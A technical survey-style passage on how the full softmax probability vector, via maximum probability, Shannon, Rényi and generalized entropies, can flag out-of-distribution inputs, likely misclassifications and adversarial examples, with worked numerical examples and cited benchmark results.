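# Using the full softmax probability vector to detect anomalies, quantify uncertainty and resist adversarial inputs

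## The softmax probability vector and how its signals are tested

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. For each input it computes a softmax vector, which lists one probability per class. Most systems use only the largest entry, reporting the winning class and perhaps its probability. The remaining entries, called the non-maximal probabilities, take no extra computation. Researchers have tried to use them to recognise inputs unlike the training data, to estimate how much to trust a prediction, and to detect or withstand inputs altered to cause errors. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) note in *Explorations of the Softmax Space* that Bayesian methods of estimating uncertainty need a great deal of computation, while a softmax layer is usually already present. It remains unclear how much the other probabilities add to the largest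 one, and whether they remain useful against an attacker.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one. With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

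These networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a single training example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss on a single example does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

The way a network divides probability among the wrong classes still carries information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) describe these probabilities as a side effect of training. In their example, a network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, yet one far higher than it gives "carrot". They also trained a small network to imitate a large one's probabilities on images of handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a 3. After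 they corrected a single bias term, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although its only information about 3s was the probability that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. Hinton and colleagues caution that training barely constrains the very negative logits, so the smallest probabilities may be mostly noise. They treat the balance between signal and noise as an empirical matter.

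Two five-class vectors will serve as running examples:

A = (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

B = (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10)

Vectors A and B have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), 0.60, but different Shannon entropies. Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for five classes entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 5 = 1.61, when all classes are equally probable. A has an entropy of 0.81 nats and B has 1.23. The 0.60 entry contributes 0.31 nats to each, so the whole difference comes from the non-maximal probabilities.

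In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) found both shapes in the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a photograph of a dog, "cat" came a close second and "truck" was far behind, much as in A. For an image from a different collection, one output was large and the others were close together, as in B. The researchers found the same tendency over whole datasets. Among images whose top logit was equally far above the average of the rest, the remaining logits were usually more unequal for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

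Their method also uses temperature, a number T that divides every logit before softmax is applied. Softmax normally uses T = 1, and a higher T flattens the vector. At T = 2 the three-class example becomes 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The winning class stays the same, but the ranking of different inputs by MSP can change. A and B have the same MSP at T = 1, but at T = 2 their MSPs are 0.46 and 0.38. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature leaves the MSP ranking unchanged, but this is true only with two classes, where the vector is (p, 1 − p) and the maximum determines the other probability. With more classes, MSP at high temperature already contains some of the information in the non-maximal probabilities, which affects any comparison that presents it as a maximum-only score.

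### Three tasks

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or class that the training data did not cover; other inputs are in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes (a cartoon of a cat), from semantic shift, where it is not (an aeroplane shown to a cat–dog classifier).

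Judging whether a prediction is right is a separate task that arises even with ordinary inputs. According to Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, misclassified ordinary inputs typically lie near the boundary between two classes. A system that can detect these errors can use selective classification, which means declining to answer when the score is too low.

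The third task concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, usually in ways a person would not notice, so that the classifier mislabels them. They can lie near a class boundary or far outside the training data, depending on the attack.

A and B show how these tasks conflict. Taken at face value, both vectors imply a 40% chance of error, so the difference between them is irrelevant for judging the prediction. B looks more like the output for an unfamiliar input, because no rival class stands out. An attack that stops as soon as it pushes an image over a class boundary may well produce a vector like A, with the true class just behind the false one. A detector that rejects high-entropy vectors would reject B before A, which is the wrong order for detecting that attack.

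### AUROC and FPR95

MSP and entropy are post-hoc scores, computed from a trained classifier without retraining it. They rank inputs by trustworthiness, with entropy's sign reversed so that a higher score means a more trustworthy input. Two measures of ranking quality dominate the literature.

Suppose a detector scores twenty in-distribution inputs and five out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Eighteen of the in-distribution inputs score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.62 and 0.45. The OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD one. The top eighteen score higher in all 90 of their pairs, the input at 0.62 in two and the input at 0.45 in one. That makes 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%, compared with 50% for guessing.

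FPR95 instead measures errors at a single threshold. To accept 95% of the familiar inputs, nineteen of the twenty, the threshold must drop to 0.62. Three of the five OOD inputs are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 60%. The same scores give an excellent AUROC but a poor FPR95 because a few low-scoring familiar inputs pull the threshold down. This can also happen with real data. Liang and colleagues report a case in which MSP had an AUROC of 95.3% but still accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

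Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ on which group counts as positive, which changes the meaning of FPR95. Here FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. Under the other convention, it is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) presents both conventions. In the toy example, the detector rejects two familiar inputs when it catches all five OOD inputs, so FPR95 under the other convention is 10% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under both.

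### The 2016 baseline

MSP owes its place as the standard score to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech and measured how well MSP alone separated right from wrong predictions, and familiar from OOD inputs. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Training data | AUROC, right vs wrong predictions | AUROC, familiar vs OOD inputs | Mean MSP on wrong predictions |
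|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97 | 91 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 93 | 96 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 87 | 90 | 66 |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 82 | 94 | 74 |
| 15 newsgroups (topics of posts) | 89 | 75 | 53 |

The result was surprising because, as the last column shows, wrong predictions carried high probabilities, and random noise fed to the digit classifier received an average MSP of 91%. These probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning that they did not match observed frequencies. But real digits mostly scored even higher, so ranking inputs by MSP still separated digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%. The ranking worked less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, the AUROC against weblog text was only 61%.

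Hendrycks and Gimpel report in a footnote that they also tested the whole vector. They measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which is the vector's entropy subtracted from the logarithm of the number of classes, and found detection results that were highly correlated with those of MSP. *Generative Cross-Entropy (2026)* scored networks trained on CIFAR-10 against two other image collections. Entropy beat MSP in all twelve pairings, but by only 0.15 to 0.54 points of AUROC.

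Hendrycks and Gimpel improved on maximum softmax probability (MSP) by adding a module that used the network's internal representations and its reconstruction of the input. Average AUROC on a speech task rose from 80% to 97%, but the module had seen artificially distorted examples in training, an advantage MSP did not have.

MSP is still the usual baseline, though harder tests have shown its limits. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from the 1,000-class ImageNet validation photographs, MSP's FPR95 ranged from 70.5% to 85.8% across eight classifiers. None of the 21 detectors tested there had an FPR95 below 64.4% with any of those classifiers.

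### Why success does not carry over

Many later scores beat MSP at finding OOD inputs but lose to it at finding errors. *OpenMix* (2023) reports this for four strong OOD methods. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that several newer detectors improved partly by giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. This helps OOD detection, because the detector should accept familiar images, but it makes errors harder to catch. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats unfamiliarity as only a proxy for wrong predictions, which are what a safety monitor should catch. That seems right for covariate shift, where the classifier may still be correct. Under semantic shift every prediction is wrong, so detecting an unfamiliar input also detects an error.

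Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that a softmax vector expresses uncertainty about which known class to choose. An input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar, and many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with OOD images, scores based on the logits reached an AUROC of only about 60%. A network may also confidently assign an unfamiliar object to a known class. Over 14 networks, the average FPR95 of MSP, entropy and two scores computed directly from the logits exceeded 60%. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. Their evidence establishes that some errors remain however the score is computed from the vector, but a score with such errors can still rank inputs far better than chance.

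The performance of softmax scores varies most across adversarial attacks. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tests the same scores on errors, OOD images and attacks, using two networks trained on CIFAR-100. MSP had an AUROC of 87% and 90% on errors and between 82% and 90% on OOD images. It reached 93% to 96% against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, because with the settings used these attacks left the false class only slightly ahead of the true one. It fell to between 50% and 56%, close to guessing, against the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, which drive the network to a wrong answer with high confidence. A score based on the Gini impurity, which depends on the squares of all the probabilities, fell to the same level, because the other entries contribute little once an attack has moved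 nearly all the probability to one class. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, is a harder test than these four, which targeted only the classifier.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of the softmax vector use different methods, so their results generalise to different degrees. Mathematical results about a score hold for every vector, or for every network that meets certain assumptions. Experiments are needed to check whether a real network meets those assumptions.

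Benchmarks test these scores on particular pairs of datasets, and the choice of pair can decide the result. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) constructs one artificial pair on which MSP has an AUROC of 100%, because the OOD points lie near the class boundary, and another on which it has 0%, because they lie far beyond the familiar data. *In or Out?* (2023) adds that for many applications nobody can specify a "true" distribution of unfamiliar inputs to test against. A benchmark can therefore show that a score helps on certain kinds of data, and consistent results over many pairs are stronger evidence than one large gain.

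With a coverage guarantee, a classifier gives a set of candidate classes instead of a single answer, and on average the set contains the right class with a chosen frequency, say 90%. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, so it does not apply to OOD inputs.

Training experiments change the network to make its probabilities more informative. They can show whether a different vector would be more useful, but because the classifier also changes, an improvement may have little to do with the method used to read the vector.

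One successful adversarial attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not try hard enough.

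## Mathematical results on what the vector can reveal

With two classes, the larger probability m determines the other, 1 − m. The entropy is −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), and the Gini impurity (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities) is 2m(1 − m). Both fall steadily as m rises from 0.5 to 1. So does any other uncertainty score that treats both classes alike and grows as the probabilities become more even. All such scores therefore rank inputs exactly as MSP does and have the same AUROC on any two-class task, such as classifying IMDB film reviews.

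With three or more classes, the rankings can disagree. Compare vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), with a new one:

C = (0.50, 0.47, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)

C has a lower maximum probability than B, so MSP ranks it as less trustworthy. But C also has lower entropy (0.84 nats, compared with 1.23 for B), so entropy ranks it as more trustworthy.

Such disagreements become rarer as the classifier grows more confident. Entropy splits into two parts:

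H = h(m) + (1 − m) × H(rest)

Here h(m) is the two-class entropy given above, and H(rest) is the entropy of the non-maximal probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. With K classes, H(rest) is at most ln(K − 1), so the way the remaining probability is divided can add at most (1 − m) ln(K − 1) to the entropy. For five classes, that is 0.55 nats at an MSP of 0.60 but only 0.014 nats at 0.99. Ranking inputs by entropy instead of MSP can therefore switch the order of an input with an MSP of 0.99 and another input only if the other's MSP is between about 0.987 and 0.992. This helps explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a whole-vector score gave much the same results as MSP.

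### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of c, and pᵢ is the true probability that class i is correct. Answering "class i" then has an expected loss of 1 − pᵢ. Choosing the most probable class gives the lowest expected loss, 1 − MSP, so the classifier should abstain when 1 − MSP is greater than c. If c is 0.2, it should answer only when MSP is at least 0.8. This rule doesn't use the non-maximal probabilities, so it treats A and B the same way.

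This is Chow's rule. Chow (1957) derived an optimal system for machine reading of printed characters, with separate weights for different errors, for rejection and for correct recognition. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the solution for general costs and gives the equal-cost version as a special case. Chow's better-known 1970 paper treats only equal costs. The rule needs little information about the probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which studies rules that avoid estimating probabilities, gives a two-class example in which a classifier with an abstention cost of 0.2 acts the same way whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

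Many users would rather set a target than assign a penalty to abstaining. They may want to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a limit, or to answer a fixed share of inputs with the fewest errors. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that both goals lead to the same strategy as a fixed penalty, which is to rank inputs by expected loss and reject those above a threshold. So if the vector gives the true probabilities and all errors are equally bad, no function of it can beat MSP at catching errors. Where entropy ranks inputs differently from MSP, it does worse. For example, C is wrong half the time and B 40% of the time, so a system that must reject one of them should reject C, but ranking by entropy would lead it to reject B.

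Entropy is the right score when users act on the whole list of probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy instead of a simple count of errors. The expected loss is then the entropy of the true probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated ones. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this divergence to express the optimal rejection rule, with a threshold that varies from input to input. If the estimates are exact, the divergence is zero and the rule reduces to a fixed threshold on entropy.

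### Unequal costs

Now suppose that confusing class 2 with any other class, in either direction, carries a loss of 10 and any other error carries a loss of 1. Answering "class 1" has an expected loss of 0.37 × 10 + 0.03 × 1 = 3.73 for A and 0.10 × 10 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.30 for B. Every other answer has a higher expected loss. If abstaining carries a loss of 2, the classifier should answer B and abstain on A, even though their MSPs are equal. Choosing by entropy would do the opposite, since A has the lower entropy.

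In the general rule that Franc and colleagues give, the classifier computes the expected cost of every possible answer,

r(ŷ) = Σ_y p(y) × cost(y, ŷ),

where y is the true class and ŷ the answer. It takes the cheapest answer and abstains if even that costs more than abstaining. A change in the cost table can reverse the ranking. Suppose that missing a true case of class 2 costs 10 but wrongly answering "class 2" costs only 1. The best answer is now "class 2" for both vectors, at an expected cost of 0.63 for A and 0.90 for B, so A becomes the safer input.

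The non-maximal probabilities are essential when some mistakes are more serious than others, but only if each probability is matched to its class. A symmetric score doesn't change when two entries swap places, even if the swap turns a minor mistake into a serious one.

### Wrong probabilities

Chow's rule also requires exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible to obtain in practice. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. They propose a different threshold for each class, since a network's probabilities might, for example, be too high for cats and too low for trucks. The threshold then depends on which class is predicted, but the method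 still doesn't use how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

That division can also matter. If a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the true probabilities are those at temperature 2. In that case, A and B both have a top probability of 0.60, but A's top class is correct 46% of the time and B's only 38%. C has a top probability of 0.50 and its top class is correct 42% of the time. Entropy correctly ranks C above B, but MSP reverses them.

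If the logits are instead half as large as they should be, A is right 72% of the time, B 90% and C 53%. How the remaining probability is divided is again informative, but entropy now gets all three comparisons wrong or out of proportion, and it ranks A and C above B, the most reliable of the three. Overconfidence is the more common fault in neural networks, which favours entropy. But real errors in the probabilities need not follow a single temperature, so whether entropy detects a particular network's mistakes better than MSP has to be tested on data.

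### Ambiguity and ignorance

Chow's rule assumes that one of the known classes is correct. An optimal rule for a mix of familiar and OOD inputs must also account for how likely each input is to be OOD, and even perfect class probabilities do not contain that information. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) models the classes as equally common Gaussians of the same shape. The true class probabilities are then a softmax of class scores, and each equals that class's density at the input divided by the sum of all the class densities. Any factor common to every class cancels, so two inputs can have exactly the same vector even if one is a million times rarer than the other under every class.

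If two such classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their logits at position x is 2x. The probability of the second class is 0.88 at its centre and exceeds 0.99999999 at x = 10, far beyond almost any training example. If the data also have a second dimension in which the classes do not differ, a point midway between the classes but 100 units away in that dimension gets the vector (0.5, 0.5). A point directly between the two centres, where the classes overlap, gets the same vector.

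Researchers call uncertainty from overlapping classes aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier whose largest probability is 0.3. There may be ample evidence that the chance is 0.3, or the figure may just result from the network's random starting weights. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which can differ greatly between inputs with similar probability vectors. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images whose largest probabilities are 1.0 and 0.998 but whose scores on a measure of that level are 32.49 and 14.08.

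### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that many networks give one class a probability close to 1 on extreme inputs. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

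The proof multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually has the largest logit, by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same vₖ within a region.

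As α grows, the whole vector approaches (1, 0, 0, …), so entropy fails along with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ignoring constant terms, an α of 10 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 20, 10 and 0, which raises the MSP from 0.665 to 0.99995. Raising the temperature only delays this, because a larger α cancels the increase.

Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by increasing amounts until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range, and most of the scaled inputs fell outside it. But when they forced the pixels back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still had an MSP above 95%.

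Hein and colleagues also prove that softmax does not have to behave this way. If a network's logits depend on distances to training examples and approach zero far from all of them, the network gives every class nearly the same probability there. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) instead combines the classifier with density models of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to control its confidence far from the data. Both methods use information about distance or density that an ordinary softmax vector lacks.

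### Entropy on unfamiliar images

Less extreme inputs pose a related problem. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue that entropy is reliably high for ambiguous familiar inputs but can take any value for out-of-distribution ones. Networks trained on the same data may give the same unfamiliar input low, middling or high entropy. To show this, they created Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to MNIST's handwritten digits. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but its values for out-of-distribution pictures of clothing overlapped with both.

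The confusion matters in active learning, where a network repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues gave networks a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by softmax entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%. Choosing by feature density, which measures how densely training examples surround an input in the network's internal features, raised accuracy to 70% with 240 labelled examples. When the pool held only clear digits, feature density reached 90% accuracy after 160 labels and entropy after 245. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend using feature density to measure ignorance and softmax entropy to measure ambiguity, an approach implemented in the software library *probly* (2026).

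Entropy can still perform well on benchmarks because, as Mukhoti and colleagues explain, high entropy usually indicates an unfamiliar image when few familiar images are ambiguous. In their tests, entropy separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 97.9% for feature density. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC with a ResNet-50 network was 50.7% for entropy, close to guessing, and 59.4% for feature density.

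### Why softmax scores often work anyway

If a softmax vector contained no information about unfamiliarity, its AUROC for OOD detection would be 50%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that published results usually lie between 75% and 99%, and attributes the difference to two tendencies of trained networks.

The last layer of a classifier holds a weight vector for each class. Each class's logit is the product of the length of its weight vector, the length of the input's feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training tends to make the weight vectors equally long and spread their directions evenly. It also tends to make earlier layers filter out whatever does not help to tell the known classes apart. An unfamiliar image usually lacks the features that the network has learned to detect, or has them in unusual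 combinations. Its feature vector is then shorter or less well aligned with any class, and either change flattens the softmax vector.

Pearce and colleagues condense this into a formula. For K classes, a feature vector of length r, and a cosine of s with the closest class,

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(s + 1/(K − 1))))

With ten classes, r = 10 and s = 1, MSP is 0.9999. Halving the length lowers it to 0.966, and halving the cosine instead lowers it to 0.980. The formula assumes perfectly evenly arranged weight vectors and equal logits for the losing classes, so it describes a tendency and does not guarantee a low MSP for any given OOD input.

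Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters by training small networks on three MNIST digits and using pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. All the networks classified more than 99% of the digits correctly. AUROC was 98.6% when the last layer could learn freely and 98.9% when its weights were fixed in an even arrangement, but three poor arrangements gave 69.5% to 73.6%. The filtering effect appeared when the researchers fed a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the patterns with the highest MSPs contained recognisable traces of digits.

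A larger network was then trained on each of five image collections, with the other four used as OOD inputs. The average AUROC was 87.7% for MSP, 88.4% for entropy and 92.6% for feature density. Entropy's advantage over MSP ranged from zero on MNIST to 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-100. For networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on a new task, the averages were 99.0%, 99.5% and 100.0%, respectively.

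In the first experiment, feature density fell 7.4 points short of a perfect score. Pearce and colleagues attribute this shortfall to OOD and familiar images having the same features, which would make them indistinguishable to any score computed from the last layer. They attribute the 4.2-point gap between entropy and feature density to the softmax layer. These attributions assume that their density estimate was accurate, since any error in it would count as overlapping features.

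The reply is convincing for the conditions it covers: training images with little ambiguity, unrelated images as OOD inputs, ordinary pixel values and no attacker. It does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, or the results on Dirty-MNIST, where ambiguity was common. Softmax vectors can correlate with unfamiliarity on many datasets even if they can't be used to tell whether a particular input is unfamiliar or ambiguous.

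### Several vectors instead of one

Comparing several vectors for the same input can separate the two. An ensemble obtains them from networks trained separately. Dropout obtains them from one network by randomly switching off some of its units on each pass. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out the standard way to combine the results:

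entropy of the average vector = average entropy of the vectors + mutual information

The average entropy, usually called expected entropy, measures the uncertainty within each vector. Mutual information measures how much the vectors differ. It also equals the expected information gained about the network's weights from learning the correct label, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one network gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each vector has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If both networks had instead given (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same, but the expected entropy would be 0.693 nats and the mutual information zero. The average vector therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between the networks from ambiguity they agree on.

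With more than two classes, the non-maximal probabilities can reveal disagreement that the maximum hides. If one network outputs (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and another outputs (0.60, 0.01, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01), they agree on the most likely class and its probability but disagree on the second most likely, and the mutual information is 0.22 nats.

The same arithmetic is an argument against relying on one network's entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if an ensemble's averaged predictions have similar entropies on two inputs, but its members disagree more about the first, then at least some members must have lower entropy on the first. In the two-class example, either network alone has an entropy of 0.33 nats on the disputed input and 0.69 on the ambiguous one, so it would rank the disputed input as more certain. The proof does not establish how common such members are among the networks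 that training might produce.

The variance of each class's probability across the vectors also measures disagreement, and it takes less computation than mutual information. Smith and Gal show that the sum of these variances is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the example, the sum is 0.32, close to the exact mutual information of 0.37. Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average vector. An attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore also forces mutual information down.

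In practice, the benefit depends on how ambiguous the familiar data are. On the pool full of ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing examples by an ensemble's mutual information worked much better than choosing by the entropy of its average vector. On the cleaner CIFAR-10 images, the entropy detected two of three OOD datasets slightly better. Networks can also agree on unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues extend their objection from single softmax vectors to estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

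### Neural collapse

The even arrangement of weight vectors is part of a pattern called neural collapse, which can develop late in training. In its ideal form, the feature vectors of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point. These points are equally far apart, and each lies in the direction of its class's weight vector. With K classes, the cosine between any two class directions is −1/(K − 1).

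A fully collapsed training example therefore has the same logit for every class except the predicted one. With ten classes and the lengths used above, the predicted class has a probability of 0.9999 and each of the other nine has about 0.000015. Since those nine are equal, the maximum determines them all, and entropy ranks these examples exactly as MSP does. The probabilities no longer reflect the similarities between classes that Hinton and colleagues described.

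For new inputs, the non-maximal probabilities need not be equal. A feature vector between two class directions gives a second class a high probability, as in vector A, while a feature vector far from every class direction can produce nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Unequal non-maximal probabilities would indicate that an input differs from the collapsed training examples, but it could just as easily be an unusual image from a familiar class as an OOD image.

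Real networks only approximate this ideal. Pearce and colleagues found that weight directions were nearly evenly spaced in networks with few classes, but that related classes, such as dog breeds, kept somewhat similar directions when there were many classes. The clusters of training examples also had not shrunk to points. Incomplete collapse makes possible the pattern Liang and colleagues observed, in which familiar images had more unequal losing logits than unfamiliar ones. It would also fit entropy's larger advantage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (2.0 points versus 0.3), although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

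## Benchmark tests of entropy scores on unfamiliar inputs

Shannon entropy is one of several measures of how evenly probability is spread across a vector. Others give small probabilities more or less weight than Shannon entropy does, and researchers have tested some of them as scores for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Each needs only the input's softmax vector, so a user can compute it without access to the classifier's training data or internal features.

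Entropy scores can differ more from the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when there are many classes. At an MSP of 0.99, Shannon entropy is at least 0.056 nats. Spreading the remaining 0.01 across the other classes can add up to 0.014 nats with five classes and up to 0.069 nats with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, enough to more than double the minimum.

### Rényi and collision entropy

Rényi entropy has an adjustable order α, which can be any positive number other than 1:

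H_α = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. As α grows very large, it approaches −ln(MSP), where MSP is the maximum softmax probability, and so ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. Values of α below 1 give small probabilities more weight. Raising probabilities to the power 0.1, for instance, turns 0.60 into 0.95 and 0.01 into 0.63, so a class with a probability of 0.01 counts for two thirds as much as the most likely class.

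Collision entropy, −ln Σᵢ pᵢ², is the Rényi entropy of order 2. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the vector pick the same class. Collision entropy is 0.70 for vector A and 0.92 for vector B. The Gini impurity is one minus the same sum of squares, so the two scores always rank inputs in the same order. Capelli and colleagues found that a Gini score performed near chance against high-confidence attacks, so collision entropy should too.

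### Why a negated entropy is a distance

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax vector and the uniform distribution. This divergence equals a constant minus the vector's Shannon entropy. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) shows that the same relationship holds for a much larger family of entropies.

Let G be any smooth, concave function of the vector that does not change when two entries swap places, and let u be the uniform vector, with every entry equal to 1/K. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane. The gap between G and the plane that touches it at u is therefore never negative:

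D(p, u) = G(u) + ∇G(u) · (p − u) − G(p)

This gap is called a Bregman divergence. Because G treats all classes alike, every component of its gradient at u is the same number, κ. The middle term is then κ(Σpᵢ − Σuᵢ) = κ(1 − 1) = 0, which leaves

D(p, u) = G(u) − G(p)

Since G(u) is the same for every input, ranking inputs by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by the Bregman divergence of p from the uniform vector u. This divergence measures how far p is from u, but it may not be symmetric. For the Gini impurity, it is Σpᵢ² − 1/K, the squared Euclidean distance. The result also covers rankings by Rényi entropies, because each one ranks inputs in the same order as a concave function, either Σpᵢ^α or its negative.

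All these scores therefore measure, on different scales, how far a prediction is from assigning every class equal probability. Nothing in the derivation suggests that one scale separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than another.

### The GEN score

Liu and colleagues chose the family

G_γ(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ

with an exponent γ between 0 and 1, and used the negative of this sum as their score, GEN (generalized entropy). At γ = 1 the sum would be the Gini impurity. Their preferred value is 0.1.

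For vector A, the entry 0.60 contributes (0.60 × 0.40)^0.1 = 0.867, the entry 0.37 contributes 0.864, and each of the three 0.01 entries contributes 0.630, so the total is 3.62. For B, the entry 0.60 contributes 0.867 and each of the four 0.10 entries contributes 0.786, so the total is 4.01. The uniform vector's total is 4.16, which is 0.54 higher than A's and 0.15 higher than B's.

The small exponent makes the sum rise very steeply as a probability increases from zero. In GEN, an entry of 0.01 contributes 73% as much as an entry of 0.60, compared with about 15% in Shannon entropy, where it contributes 0.046 nats. Even a probability of one in a million adds 0.25 to the GEN sum.

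Liu and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because training pushes the vector for each training example towards (1, 0, 0, …). They assume that familiar test inputs will also produce vectors close to that ideal, so that small departures from it are a sign of unfamiliarity. A fourth vector shows how this can change the ranking:

D = (0.84, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04)

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
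| MSP | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Collision entropy | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Rényi entropy, order 0.1 | 1.468 | 1.575 | 1.470 | 1.507 |
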